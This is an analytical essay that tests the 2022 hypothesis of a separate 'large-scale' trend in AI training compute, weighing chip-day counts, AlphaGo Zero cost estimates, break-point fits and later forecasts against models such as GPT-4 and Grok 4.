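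Even Google's largest training runs don't show a clear jump in compute around 2015–16. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the largest Google and DeepMind models from July 2012 to May 2024 and found that compute grew 5x a year. One statistical criterion favoured a trend line with a jump, but placed the jump in January 2018, just after the AlphaGo runs ended. That line was also worse at predicting models held back from the fit, so Epoch kept the straight line. This is weak evidence against a jump in 2015, because the method required at least ten models on each side of a jump and may have ruled out a date that early.

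Universities appear twice in the table, both times with a borderline system. Libratus, the poker program, ran on a public supercomputer in Pittsburgh and used about five times as much compute as the old record trend predicted. So in January 2017, a team without a corporate budget could get well above that trend if it had access to an existing large machine.

### How many chips did the early projects use?

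Dollar figures for these projects are scarce, but several papers report how many chips the team used and for how long. OpenAI collected these numbers for its 2018 analysis. Multiplying the number of chips by the number of days gives chip-days, a rough measure of the resources a team committed.

| System | Developer | Date | Chips × days | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 2 × 5.5 | 11 |
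| VGG | University of Oxford | September 2014 | 4 × 15 | 60 |
| Seq2Seq | Google | September 2014 | 8 × 10 | 80 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Baidu | December 2015 | 16 × 5 | 80 |
| GNMT, measured run | Google | September 2016 | 96 × 9 | 864 |
| Xception | Google | October 2016 | 60 × 30 | 1,800 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Google | November 2016 | 800 × 28 | 22,400 |

Seven systems are too few to establish a trend, and their chips differ in speed and price, but the change during 2016 is large. The smallest of the three later projects used ten times as many chip-days as Deep Speech 2 had nine months earlier, and the largest used 280 times as many. None of the three is a Go program, so this evidence of a jump doesn't depend on AlphaGo. However, all three came from Google, and the jump came in 2016 rather than 2015.

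### The $35 million estimate

Sevilla and colleagues support their claim about spending with three outside estimates: $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. They warn that these figures are rough and that nobody outside the companies knows the true amounts.

The first comes from a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). DeepMind had not reported how many machines played the training games, so the post works out the number for the smaller, three-day run:

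- 4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds a move = 414 million seconds of play
- 414 million seconds / 259,200 seconds in three days = 1,595 machines
- 1,595 machines × 4 TPUs = 6,380 TPUs
- 6,380 TPUs × 72 hours × $6.50 an hour = $3.0 million

For the 40-day run, the post uses 29 million games and doubles the time per move to 0.8 seconds because the network was twice as deep. That comes to 5.4 million TPU-hours, or $35 million at Google's March 2018 public rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour.

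The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs inflate the result. If a move in the larger run also took 0.4 seconds, the cost falls by half. The post also charges $6.50 an hour for each of the four chips in a machine, but that price covered a whole board of four second-generation chips. One rented board could have done a machine's work at 0.8 seconds a move while running at 37% of its peak speed, which is an ordinary rate. Renting one board per machine would have cost $8.8 million.

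The post presents the $35 million as an estimate of what an outsider would pay to repeat the experiment. The rental price it uses probably includes a healthy profit margin, according to the post. DeepMind belonged to the company that made the chips and didn't need to pay that margin, so the $35 million doesn't measure DeepMind's budget.

### What the run cost the owner of the chips

Cottier and colleagues developed a method that better suits organisations that own their hardware. They estimate what the hardware cost to obtain and how much value it loses each year as better chips appear. They then add the value lost during a training run to the cost of the electricity it used. Accountants call this an amortised cost.

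Applied to AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, the calculation goes roughly as follows.

1. A first-generation TPU cost Google about $5,500. Google never sold these chips, so this figure is a compromise between an estimated manufacturing cost of $2,650 and the $11,263 that a graphics chip of equal performance would have cost.
2. The rest of the server multiplies this by 1.64 and the network between servers by a further 1.23, which makes $11,000 per chip.
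3. Hardware loses 28% of its value a year. The chips were about two years old in mid-2017, so each was worth $5,600.
4. At that value, an hour's use of a chip cost 21 cents.
5. Playing 29 million games of 200 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move on four chips, took 2.6 million chip-hours. The total is about $530,000 before electricity.

In the first version of their study, Cottier and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $600,000 and called it the most expensive model of its time. That is about a sixtieth of the blog post's estimate of $35 million. They expect their figures for models trained on TPUs to be right only within a factor of five, but even five times their estimate, $3 million, would be less than a tenth of the blog post's.

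An amortised cost can understate the cost of setting up a project, because someone has to own all the chips before anyone can use them for 40 days. The run would have used about 2,700 chips, which would have cost around $30 million new, including servers and networking. OpenAI believed in 2018 that the largest runs used hardware bought for single-digit millions of dollars. The two figures are compatible only because the estimates are so uncertain. For TPUs, Cottier and colleagues allow for a purchase cost anywhere from a fifth of their estimate to four times it.

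AlphaGo Zero's cost doesn't fit the old trend even if we use the lower figure instead of $35 million. Deep Speech 2 used 80 chip-days, which would cost about $700 by the same method even if its graphics cards had been as expensive as Nvidia's K80, a data-centre card that sold for $5,000. AlphaGo Zero cost more than 800 times as much, less than two years later. The architecture search cost between $60,000 and $120,000, depending on how its older chips are valued, or roughly 85 to 170 times as much as Deep Speech 2. So the resources that Google and DeepMind put into a few projects did jump.

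### Why do the cited costs fall?

The three cited costs fall from $35 million to $12 million to $4.6 million, even though the hypothesis is about rising budgets. Better hardware explains only part of this drop. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 used nearly the same amount of compute, so the cited figures imply that an operation became more than seven times cheaper in under three years. At the rate of improvement Cottier and colleagues use for graphics chips, it should have become about 2.3 times cheaper.

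Most of the fall probably comes from combining estimates made in different ways. AlphaStar's cost is especially uncertain, since public estimates of its compute have differed by a factor of 40. Under a single method, GPT-3 cost more than AlphaGo Zero, not less. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of developing GPT-3, including experiments, at $4 million, and they assume that development typically takes 2.2 times as much compute as the final run. That puts the final run at about $1.8 million, three times their figure for AlphaGo Zero.

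That is slow growth, about 1.5x a year, but both estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more. The cited costs therefore neither support nor refute the hypothesis.

### Growth in costs since October 2015

The 2024 study gives much better evidence for the period after the supposed jump. Cottier and colleagues selected models that were among the ten largest by compute when they appeared, which left 41 models up to the end of 2023. They found that the amortised cost of the final training run grew 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive, at $40 million, though the hardware it was trained on cost about $800 million to buy.

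Other methods give similar growth rates. Using public rental prices instead gives 2.5x a year, although the individual costs are about twice as high. Leaving out models trained on TPUs, whose prices are the least certain, raises the rate to 3.0x.

Individual costs are harder to check, because few developers publish both their spending and their hardware use. Meta's OPT-175B team recorded a rate of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The study's estimate for that run is $1.5 million by its rental method and $700,000 by its amortised method. So the amortised figures are best read as the cost to an efficient owner, and some developers paid more.

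However, the study can't show whether spending jumped in 2015. The team excluded everything before 1 October 2015, the 2022 paper's start date for the large-scale era.

Before AlphaGo, the compute of record-setting models doubled every 7.2 months, which is growth of 3.2x a year. Computation per dollar on graphics chips grew about 1.4x a year, so spending on the largest runs must already have been growing by roughly 2.3x a year, almost exactly the rate found for 2015 to 2023. The sudden rise in budgets between these two periods still needs explaining.

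### A decision, a technique or spare chips?

Sevilla and colleagues favour the explanation that developers chose to spend more, either for publicity or to make a product they could sell. Their evidence is the three cost estimates above.

OpenAI proposed a technical cause. The usual way to train one network on many chips is to give each chip a share of the examples and average the adjustments the chips compute. Adding chips means averaging over more examples before each update, but beyond some point this hardly changes the average, so the extra chips speed up learning very little. According to OpenAI, this made runs on more than about 100 chips poor value between 2014 and 2016, however much a company was willing to spend.

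Several developments then raised the limit. Researchers learned to train with very large batches of examples. In architecture search, chips could train thousands of separate networks while exchanging little data. Expert iteration, the general form of AlphaGo Zero's method of learning from its own searches, uses independent games that thousands of chips can play at once. TPUs made each operation cheaper, and faster connections between chips reduced the time they spent waiting.

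A third explanation, which Epoch AI suggested in 2024, is that machine learning experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computing power available, a situation it called a "compute overhang". Once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation and offered it mainly to account for the slowdown around 2018. If this explanation is right, training compute would have grown fast for several years rather than jumped suddenly.

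The types of project favour the technical explanation. The table lists seven Google and DeepMind systems up to the end of 2017. Four of them (AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero) used search to produce training games, and a fifth was an architecture search. The other two, AlphaGo Fan and GNMT, are the least certain to lie above the old trend. If Google had simply decided to spend more on flagship projects, we would also expect some very large image or speech models, since these mattered more to its products than Go did.

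AlphaGo Zero also fits the spare-chip explanation. Google built its first TPU to run trained networks for its products, and was using it by 2015. Self-play consists almost entirely of running a network, so DeepMind could use those chips for training. OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that companies still did most of their neural network computing to serve users, and could switch those chips to training. Self-play games are independent, so they can run on chips scattered across many data centres. This may also explain how AlphaGo Zero could use thirty times the 1e22 FLOP at which Epoch AI thought dedicated clusters became necessary.

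The three explanations can all be partly true. DeepMind needed a method that could use thousands of chips, Google needed to have the chips, and somebody had to approve their use for Go. Google's internal records could show which of these changed in 2015 and 2016:

- Orders for new chips on AlphaGo's account would point to a decision to spend. If the chips had been installed for other products and stood idle for part of the day, the spare-capacity account would be right.
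- Requests for larger training runs that managers refused before 2015 and approved afterwards would also indicate a change in willingness to pay. If researchers had never asked, because larger runs didn't help, the limit was technical.

Without those records, the best available test is how other companies behaved. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method in October 2017. If technique had been the only obstacle, rich competitors could have trained something as large within a year or so, but none did until 2020. Perhaps they lacked the chips, since nobody outside Google could rent a TPU before 2018, or perhaps they saw no reason to spend so much on a game. Google also trained nothing larger for several years. That makes a lasting new policy of large budgets unlikely, but it would fit a single expensive project undertaken for publicity.

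Spending explains compute growth better for the years after 2018. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, as updated in September 2025, using more chips has been the most important driver of frontier compute growth since 2018, ahead of longer training and faster chips. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models to the number of chips, and 48% among the five largest. Companies had to buy or rent those chips, so the 2022 paper's account of budgets describes the period from GPT-3 onwards better than the period it was meant to explain.

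### Companies and universities

A university team trained AlexNet on two graphics cards in 2012, and another trained VGG on four in 2014, hardware that a single research group could afford. By 2016 Google was using hundreds of chips at a time. This part of the claim about corporations has held up best, because the gap between university and corporate hardware has kept growing.

An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, with a public grant of about €3 million. The hardware figures that Cottier and colleagues report imply a training compute of 6e23 FLOP, which would have put BLOOM on the large-scale trend line in the 2022 paper. GPT-4 appeared eight months later with about 2e25 FLOP, more than thirty times as much.

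Public projects have also grown. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6e24 FLOP, a third of the total for GPT-4, which was released two and a half years earlier. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 1e25 FLOP, each costing tens of millions of dollars to train.

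Companies also own 80% of AI supercomputers, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference that summarises Epoch AI's findings. Universities are probably further behind than this figure suggests, because government laboratories own many of the remaining machines and academics have to compete for time on them.

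## Does one trend that slowed down fit the data better?

The large-scale hypothesis was partly an attempt to reconcile two findings about growth rates. In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than 11x a year. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov found in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the largest runs had hardly grown since 2018. Sevilla and colleagues summarise his result as a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, or growth of at most 1.4x a year.

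If compute had kept growing at OpenAI's rate, the largest model of May 2020 would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero by Lyzhov's estimate, and slightly less than AlphaGo Zero by Epoch AI's.

OpenAI's doubling time depends heavily on where its data stopped. Training compute grew 300,000-fold, or 18.2 doublings, in the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, so those two systems alone give a doubling time of 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put one of the largest models of 2020 at 600,000 times AlexNet's training compute. If that model was GPT-3, the 31 months after AlphaGo Zero added only one doubling, and the doubling time for the whole period rises to 4.8 months.

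The plateau also depended on a few estimates. Lyzhov calculated 1.8e23 FLOP for Google's Meena and about 3e22 each for the dense version of GShard and for iGPT-XL, all below AlphaGo Zero. The highest estimate for AlphaStar, 2.4e24 FLOP, was about 40 times too high. A reader had objected that this figure would have kept OpenAI's trend roughly on course, but once it was corrected, no known run came close to the old trend.

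### The comparison by period

Sevilla and colleagues tried to reconcile the two findings by splitting their own data at AlphaZero (December 2017), where OpenAI's data ended. The large-scale rows start with AlphaGo Fan in 2015.

| Models | Doubling time to December 2017 (95% interval) | Doubling time from December 2017 to February 2022 | Doubling time, both periods together | Fitted level in December 2017: earlier line, later line (FLOP) |
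|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2), 31 models | 4.5 months (3.3 to 7.1), 62 models | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.8) | 1e21, 5e19 |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months (3.2 to 7.8), 24 models | 4.2 months (3.1 to 6.0), 47 models | 5.7 months (5.0 to 6.8) | 1e20, 2e19 |
| Large-scale | 3.0 months (2.1 to 3.5), 7 models | 8.7 months (5.4 to 14.6), 15 models | 10.7 months (7.8 to 27.2) | 3e23, 1e22 |

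The authors saw two possible readings of the data. Either a single trend slowed from a doubling time of about four months to about five, or the trend split in late 2015 and regular-scale models kept growing at almost the same pace. If the trend split, OpenAI estimated such a fast rate because its trend line began with regular-scale models and ended with large-scale ones.

Neither reading accounts for the last column. For all models together, the earlier line ends at 1e21 FLOP and the later one starts at 5e19, twenty times lower, which is why the doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either part. A trend that only slowed down would not fall twentyfold in a month. The regular-scale lines don't join up either, but the drop there is only fivefold and could easily be noise.

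The dividing date probably explains much of this, because it falls right after the big AlphaGo runs. Splitting the data just after any cluster of very high points will show fast growth before the split and a drop at it. The modest change from 3.7 to 4.5 months is therefore poor evidence that milestone models in general slowed down, especially since the two intervals overlap almost completely.

### Does the split explain the difference from OpenAI?

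OpenAI's doubling time was 3.4 months and the 2022 paper's was 5.7. Sevilla and colleagues thought that analyses like OpenAI's had overstated the pace by about a factor of two. Sample selection isn't the main reason for the gap, because the 31 milestone models from the same years give 3.7 months, nearly the same as OpenAI's 15 systems. OpenAI had chosen systems that used a lot of compute for their time and left out several famous ones that didn't, such as the original Transformer from 2017, which introduced the network design behind today's language models.

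Sevilla and colleagues argue that either extending the period or treating the large-scale models separately can explain the gap on its own. Extending the data to 2022 with all models kept together does explain it, since the doubling time rises from 3.7 to 5.7 months. Separating the large-scale models instead raises it only to 4.5 months, which is about half the change when measured in orders of magnitude a year. Over the full period, the doubling time is 5.7 months with or without the large-scale models.

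So the split isn't needed to explain why the 2022 paper found slower growth than OpenAI. It could still correctly describe the largest systems, which OpenAI and Lyzhov were studying.

### The authors' two reasons

Sevilla and colleagues gave two reasons for favouring the split. One was the change in funding, which can't show whether there were two trends because a single trend with a jump in it would also have required more money. The other was that the large-scale trend better predicted what happened after 2017.

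Their point about prediction rests on an uneven comparison. They note that the single trend failed after 2017, which is true of a line fitted to data up to 2017. But they fitted the large-scale trend to data up to 2022, so it had already taken in the developments it was supposed to predict. A fairer test would extend all the pre-2018 lines at their own rates for the 50 months to February 2022 and compare them with the later fits:

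| Models | Level expected in February 2022 (FLOP) | Level of the later fit (FLOP) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1e25 | 1e23 | about 100x |
| Regular-scale | 2e23 | 3e22 | about 7x |
| Large-scale | 3e28 | 6e23 | about 50,000x |

The split helps with the regular-scale models, for which the old rate held up fairly well, but it does far worse than the single trend on the large-scale models. A supporter of the split could fairly reply that nobody should extrapolate from seven points, most of them versions of one program. But then there was no usable large-scale trend in 2017, and the first real test of one came after the paper was published.

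The large-scale group also slowed down at the same date, and its row is the only one in the comparison by period where the two intervals don't overlap. Dividing the models into two classes therefore removes the slight, uncertain slowdown in the regular-scale models but leaves the large one in the large-scale models. The split doesn't explain why the biggest projects grew so much more slowly after 2017.

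Sevilla and colleagues suggested four causes for slower growth in this group:

- A worldwide chip shortage from 2020 to 2022 made graphics chips scarce and expensive.
- The largest models no longer fitted on one machine, and dividing them among many took specialist engineers.
- Costs were reaching a level at which budgets couldn't keep growing as fast. One estimate put Google's T5 project at $10 million.
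- Companies may have trained larger models without publishing them.

The chip shortage came too late to explain a change at the end of 2017, though it may have prolonged one. The other three causes could have been at work by then, and none of them requires a separate class of models.

### Lohn's bent line

A single trend that slowed down can be represented by a line that bends. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tested such a line on Epoch AI's data. Lohn kept only models that had used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, then compared a straight line with a line that could change slope once.

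The bent line fitted far better. Lohn used two standard scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra adjustable numbers. Under the Akaike information criterion, the odds that the straight line was the better description were one in fifty million. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the bent line led by 32 points, and Lohn counts a lead of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. The slowdown began around 2017.

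Those odds favor the bend too strongly, because the selection rule helps to create it. In Epoch AI's data, AlphaGo Zero held the record of 3.4e23 FLOP for almost four years. During that time, a model qualified only if it used at least 3.4e22 FLOP, and none exceeded the record. A fit to points in that range is bound to be fairly flat, whatever was happening just below it. Epoch AI similarly criticizes the rule for being more sensitive to outliers than a running top ten.

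Lohn also pointed to the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, which widened from roughly 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. This is weaker evidence, because a company can wait longer between models and make each one much larger.

The analysis does not rule out a second trend. Lohn thought that compute for all models might be growing more smoothly, and at a lower level, than compute for the most compute-intensive ones. Testing that would require a representative dataset of all models, which is hard to assemble.

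### Epoch AI's break-point tests

In 2024 Epoch AI ran a broader comparison on 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024, and separately on the frontier models among them. It fitted a straight line on the logarithmic plot (plain exponential growth), a line with a bend, a line that could both bend and jump at the same point, and a curve that keeps getting steeper. It scored each fit mainly by BIC, which is k ln(n) − 2 ln(L), where k is the number of adjustable quantities, n is the number of models and L is how probable the fit makes the data. A lower score is better, and researchers conventionally treat a difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence for the lower-scoring fit.

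| Models | Shape | BIC compared with a straight line (90% interval) | Best date for the break (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable | Bend | 6 worse (10 better to 8 worse) | December 2018 (November 2013 to October 2023) |
| All notable | Jump | 9 worse (13 better to 9 worse) | December 2018 (April 2013 to October 2023) |
| Frontier | Bend | 38 better (23 to 56) | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) |
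| Frontier | Jump | 44 better (24 to 72) | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) |
| Frontier, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | Bend | 21 better (9 to 39) | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) |
| Frontier, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | Jump | 19 better (7 to 42) | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) |

Plain exponential growth fits the data for all notable models about as well as the alternatives. When Epoch AI resampled the data 1,000 times, the bent line scored better than the straight one in 42% of the samples. A chi-squared test favors a break, with a p-value of about 0.01, but such tests usually overstate the evidence when the break date was also chosen to fit the data. The possible dates for the break cover almost the entire period, as one would expect if there were no real break.

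Frontier models are different. Both broken lines beat the straight one in every resample, and the result survives the removal of the two AlphaGo outliers, which account for nearly half of the bent line's lead. It also holds for anything from the top five models to the top twenty. Epoch AI concluded that frontier growth had slowed to about 4x a year after 2018, close to the rate for notable models as a whole. (On Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, as updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020.)

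By 2024, the team that proposed the large-scale era had reinterpreted its own result. In its analysis that year, Epoch AI cites the slow growth of the 2022 paper's large-scale models as suggestive evidence that growth at the frontier had slowed, rather than as the growth rate of a separate class of models.

### How much of the bend comes from the sample?

Bending the line improves BIC a lot but improves prediction only slightly. Without the AlphaGo pair, the average squared error on frontier models held back from the fit is 0.53 for the straight line and 0.51 for the bent one. BIC probably overstates how much separate evidence there is, because it treats the models as independent even though a model enters the running top ten only by beating earlier ones.

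Growing coverage of the field could also produce a bend. When the data include only a few models a year, almost every new one enters the running top ten, because compute is growing generally and there are few earlier models to exceed, but once the data include many models a year, a new model has to be large for its time to enter. As coverage improves, the "frontier" therefore narrows from nearly every model to those at the top of the range, and the frontier line rises faster than compute itself.

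We can estimate the size of this effect from the 2022 dataset, which has about three models a year before 2016 and 13 a year afterwards. We assume that the overall trend grows steadily by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and that models are normally distributed around it, with a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude. A new model qualifies if the expected number of earlier models exceeding it is below ten. Qualifying models average 0.14 standard deviations above the overall trend at three models a year and 0.86 at 13 a year, a difference of 0.9 orders of magnitude. Tripling both rates, to allow for the larger 2024 database, hardly changes this difference.

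Spread over the eight years to 2018, that would make steady growth of 4.2x a year look like 5.5x. Epoch AI found that frontier compute grew 6.9x a year from 2010 to June 2020, so better coverage might explain about half of the apparent slowdown. This estimate is crude, but the real slowdown was probably smaller than the fitted rates imply.

### A plateau while language models caught up

Growth in training compute slowed later for language models than for the frontier as a whole. Among the ten largest language models at any time, Epoch AI found that the slowdown began in mid-2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. It explains the timing this way: language models started from a low level, grew quickly as the field became popular, and slowed once they reached the scale of the largest systems of any kind.

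This gives a more concrete account of the years that puzzled Lyzhov. The compute record did not rise because the largest systems were Go programs that nobody had a reason to enlarge, while language models used less compute but were still growing fast. The original Transformer used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7e18 FLOP, according to OpenAI. GPT-3 used about 40,000 times as much three years later. That is a doubling every 2.3 months, faster than the trend that had supposedly ended. Starting from the Transformer makes the growth look faster, though. From the higher estimate for Google's 2016 translation system, the doubling time to GPT-3 is eight months.

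This kind of plateau can arise just because one field got ahead early and another took a few years to overtake it. It is neither a general slowdown nor a lasting split into two classes.

### Would two groups also produce a bend in 2018?

Lohn and Epoch AI both compared a single straight line with a single broken one. Their results are evidence against uninterrupted exponential growth at the frontier, but not directly against the split, because neither tested a model with two groups.

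The split could produce much the same bend. If a separate class of large-scale models appeared in late 2015, its members would have entered the running top ten one by one. The 2022 paper counts seven such models by the end of 2017, and the next clear cases date from 2019, so ordinary models would have kept some of the ten places until then. The top-ten average would have climbed steeply as large-scale models replaced ordinary ones, then grown at the large-scale group's slower rate.

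The two accounts differ more clearly about 2015, because only the split implies a jump or a sudden steepening then. All of the best-fitting dates for frontier models fall in 2018, and three of the four intervals exclude 2015. The exception is the interval for the line with a jump, fitted without the AlphaGo pair. However, Epoch AI allowed each line just one break. If growth sped up in 2015 and slowed in 2018, the fit would have picked up only the larger change. A fit with two breaks would show whether the data contain any sign of the earlier one.

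The result for all notable models can't rule out a split either. If a quarter of the models after 2015 were 2.3 orders of magnitude above the rest, the average would rise by only about 0.6 orders of magnitude, less than half the usual scatter. A search for breaks in the average could easily miss a step of that size.

A direct test would let each AI model after some date belong to either of two lines, then compare that fit with the others by BIC. The two-line fit would need about five extra quantities: a starting date, the share of models on the upper line, and that line's level, slope and scatter. With 333 models, each extra quantity adds 5.8 points to the BIC, so the penalty would be about 29 points, compared with about 12 for a bend. Two lines would have to fit the data considerably better than one bent line to get a better score.

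## Did the two trends hold after 2022?

As far as anyone can tell, the lower trend kept roughly its old growth rate after early 2022. The upper, large-scale trend did not keep its old rate, and by March 2023 the largest known model had used about twelve times as much compute as that trend predicted. The gap has grown since.

Evidence about the lower trend is limited. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4x a year from February 2022 to May 2024, close to the regular-scale rate of 4.3x. But the 90% interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x, and the figure covers all notable models, including the largest.

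### When were the lines due to meet?

The upper line was rising more slowly than the lower one, so the 2022 fits implied a date at which the split would end. In the detailed fits for 2016 to 2022, the regular-scale line ends at 2e22 FLOP with a doubling time of 5.9 months, and the large-scale line ends at 6e23 with a doubling time of 10.7 months. In orders of magnitude:

- gap in early 2022: log₁₀(6e23 / 2e22) = 1.48
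- growth of the lower line: 12 × 0.301 / 5.9 = 0.61 a year
- growth of the upper line: 12 × 0.301 / 10.7 = 0.34 a year
- time until they meet: 1.48 / (0.61 − 0.34) = 5.5 years

The lines would therefore meet in mid-2027, at about 4e25 FLOP. The slightly different figures in the paper's summary table give early 2028, and those in its threshold check give early 2029. Uncertainty about the slopes matters far more. The difference between them has a standard error of about 0.12, so the lines could meet at any time from 2025 to the 2060s.

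If both trends had continued at their central rates, the average regular-scale model of December 2026 would use about 2e25 FLOP and the average large-scale model about 3e25. The gap between them would have shrunk from a factor of 1,300 in 2016 to less than a factor of two, too small to tell the two classes apart by compute.

### The forecast and the models that followed

A forecast from the large-scale trend starts at 6e23 FLOP at the beginning of 2022 and grows 2.3x a year. GPT-4 came out 1.2 years later, so the forecast for that date is 6e23 × 2.3^1.2, or 1.6e24 FLOP. The table gives the same calculation for two later models, Google's Gemini Ultra and xAI's Grok 4, along with three other forecasts.

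| Forecast (FLOP) | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale line, 2.3x a year | 1.6e24 | 3.0e24 | 1.1e25 |
| From the record of October 2021, 2.3x a year | 4.6e24 | 8.4e24 | 3.2e25 |
| From GPT-3, 4x a year | 1e25 | 4e25 | 4e26 |
| From GPT-3, 5x a year | 3e25 | 8e25 | 1e27 |
| Later estimate of actual compute | 2e25 | 5e25 | 5e26 |

The large-scale line falls short by factors of about 12, 17 and 45. This comparison is a little unfair, because the line describes the average of a group and these three models are among the largest ever trained. Earlier record-setting models were also well above the line, GPT-3 by a factor of between two and three and AlphaGo Zero by a factor of about 20, so GPT-4's factor of 12 would not be remarkable on its own.

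The second row of the table removes most of that unfairness by starting from Megatron-Turing NLG, which set the record in October 2021 with about 1.4e24 FLOP. The forecast still falls short by factors of 4, 6 and 16. Errors in the compute estimates are unlikely to explain the gap. If Grok 4 had used only a third of its estimated compute, it would still have used about five times the forecast amount. The record grew 4.8x a year between Megatron-Turing NLG and Grok 4, about twice as fast as the large-scale trend.

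The 2022 hypothesis was about flagship projects at large companies, so another way to test it, without Z-values, is to measure how fast each company's largest models grew. Epoch AI estimated these rates up to May 2024. OpenAI's largest models grew 5.3x a year from August 2017 (90% interval 2.5 to 10.2), Meta's grew 7.1x a year from July 2015 (4.8 to 10.1), and Google's grew 4.9x a year (3.8 to 6.1). All three intervals lie above 2.3x. Some of the growth at OpenAI and Meta was catching up, since both started well below Google, but that doesn't explain Google's own growth.

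### Starting from GPT-3

Epoch AI made the forecasts that start from GPT-3 to check whether its growth rates could reproduce the training compute of models it already knew about. The rates reproduced it well. Growth of 4x a year predicts half of GPT-4's estimated compute and four-fifths of Gemini Ultra's, while growth of 5x a year predicts about one and a half times the estimate for each.

A forecaster in May 2020 could not have done as well, because the rates of 4x and 5x come from data that run to May 2024 and include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI therefore repeated the fits on data from before GPT-3, when training compute had been growing 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, those rates give 8e24 to 7e25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 2e25 to 3e26 for Gemini Ultra. The actual values fall within these ranges, but the ranges are so wide that this is only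 a modest success.

Grok 4 is a better test, because xAI released it more than a year after Epoch AI published the analysis. Extending the same two lines to July 2025 gives 4e26 and 1e27 FLOP, and the estimate for Grok 4 is about 5e26.

The measured growth rate still depends heavily on the starting model. The compute of the largest model grew 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and also from AlphaGo Fan to Grok 4, using the 2022 dataset's figure for AlphaGo Fan. But it grew only 2.6x a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. Even with eight years of later data, measuring from the Go programs of 2017 gives a rate close to the 2.3x reported in 2022 for the large-scale trend.

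### From Go programs to language models

Language models were catching up with the rest of the field while the large-scale group was supposedly growing slowly. Epoch AI fitted a single line to the ten largest language models at each point from June 2017 to May 2024 and found that training compute grew about 10x a year. A line that bends in mid-2020, when these models caught up with the largest systems of any kind, fitted better. After the bend, it showed growth of 5.0x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

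Growth before the bend must have been faster than 10x a year, because the single line averages the fast years with the slow ones. The rate after the bend is less certain than it looks. Allowing the line to jump in 2020 as well as bend gives later growth of 6.7x a year, and Epoch AI considers any rate up to 7x consistent with the data.

This matters for the 2022 hypothesis because the large-scale group's membership changed almost completely. Through 2017 it consisted mainly of versions of AlphaGo, and by 2021 nearly all its new members were language models.

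A single line fitted to both the Go programs and the language models gives growth of 2.3x a year, but no particular company or type of model seems to have been growing at that rate. Training compute for the Go programs grew extremely fast and then stopped. The language models started far below them, grew more than 10x a year until they reached the same level, and then continued at about 5x a year. The fitted rate is lower because the line joins the high early points to the later ones.

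The growth rate of flagship projects differs by a factor of almost two a year depending on whether the fit begins with Go programs or language models. This counts against one possible defense of the hypothesis, that flagship projects are a category of spending and so the kind of system shouldn't matter. If that were right, the growth rate should reflect companies' budgets and hardware, not which systems the fit begins with.

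### Were the proposed causes temporary?

Sevilla and colleagues listed a chip shortage, engineering difficulties, budget limits and undisclosed models as possible reasons for the slow growth. These reasons have different implications for the years after 2022, but the paper didn't use them to make forecasts.

Graphics cards sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price in 2021, and cloud customers complained of queuing for chips that had once sat idle. If the shortage had held back the largest models, their growth should have recovered once supply improved.

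Engineering difficulties should ease as teams gain experience, although each increase in size brings new ones. Mistakes in very large runs are also expensive to correct. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test material in the training data, but it could not afford to retrain the model.

Budgets should limit training runs more as the runs grow. Microsoft reportedly gave OpenAI $500 million in cloud credits, which would cap the size of a training run if they were OpenAI's whole computing budget. Even GPT-4's final run was far below that cap, costing about $40 million by Cottier and colleagues' estimate.

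Training compute grew faster than 2.3x a year despite these limits. In Epoch AI's breakdown of frontier growth since 2018, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.7x a year, the length of runs 1.5x and the speed of each chip 1.4x, which multiply to about 3.6x. A direct fit to training compute gives 4.2x, with an 80% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The two estimates differ because some models lack data on one or more of the three factors.

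There may have been less for the four causes to explain than originally thought. A single growth rate of about 4x a year describes frontier models reasonably well from 2018 to 2024, including during and after the shortage, if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded. Growth could still have dipped for a year or two without showing up in that average.

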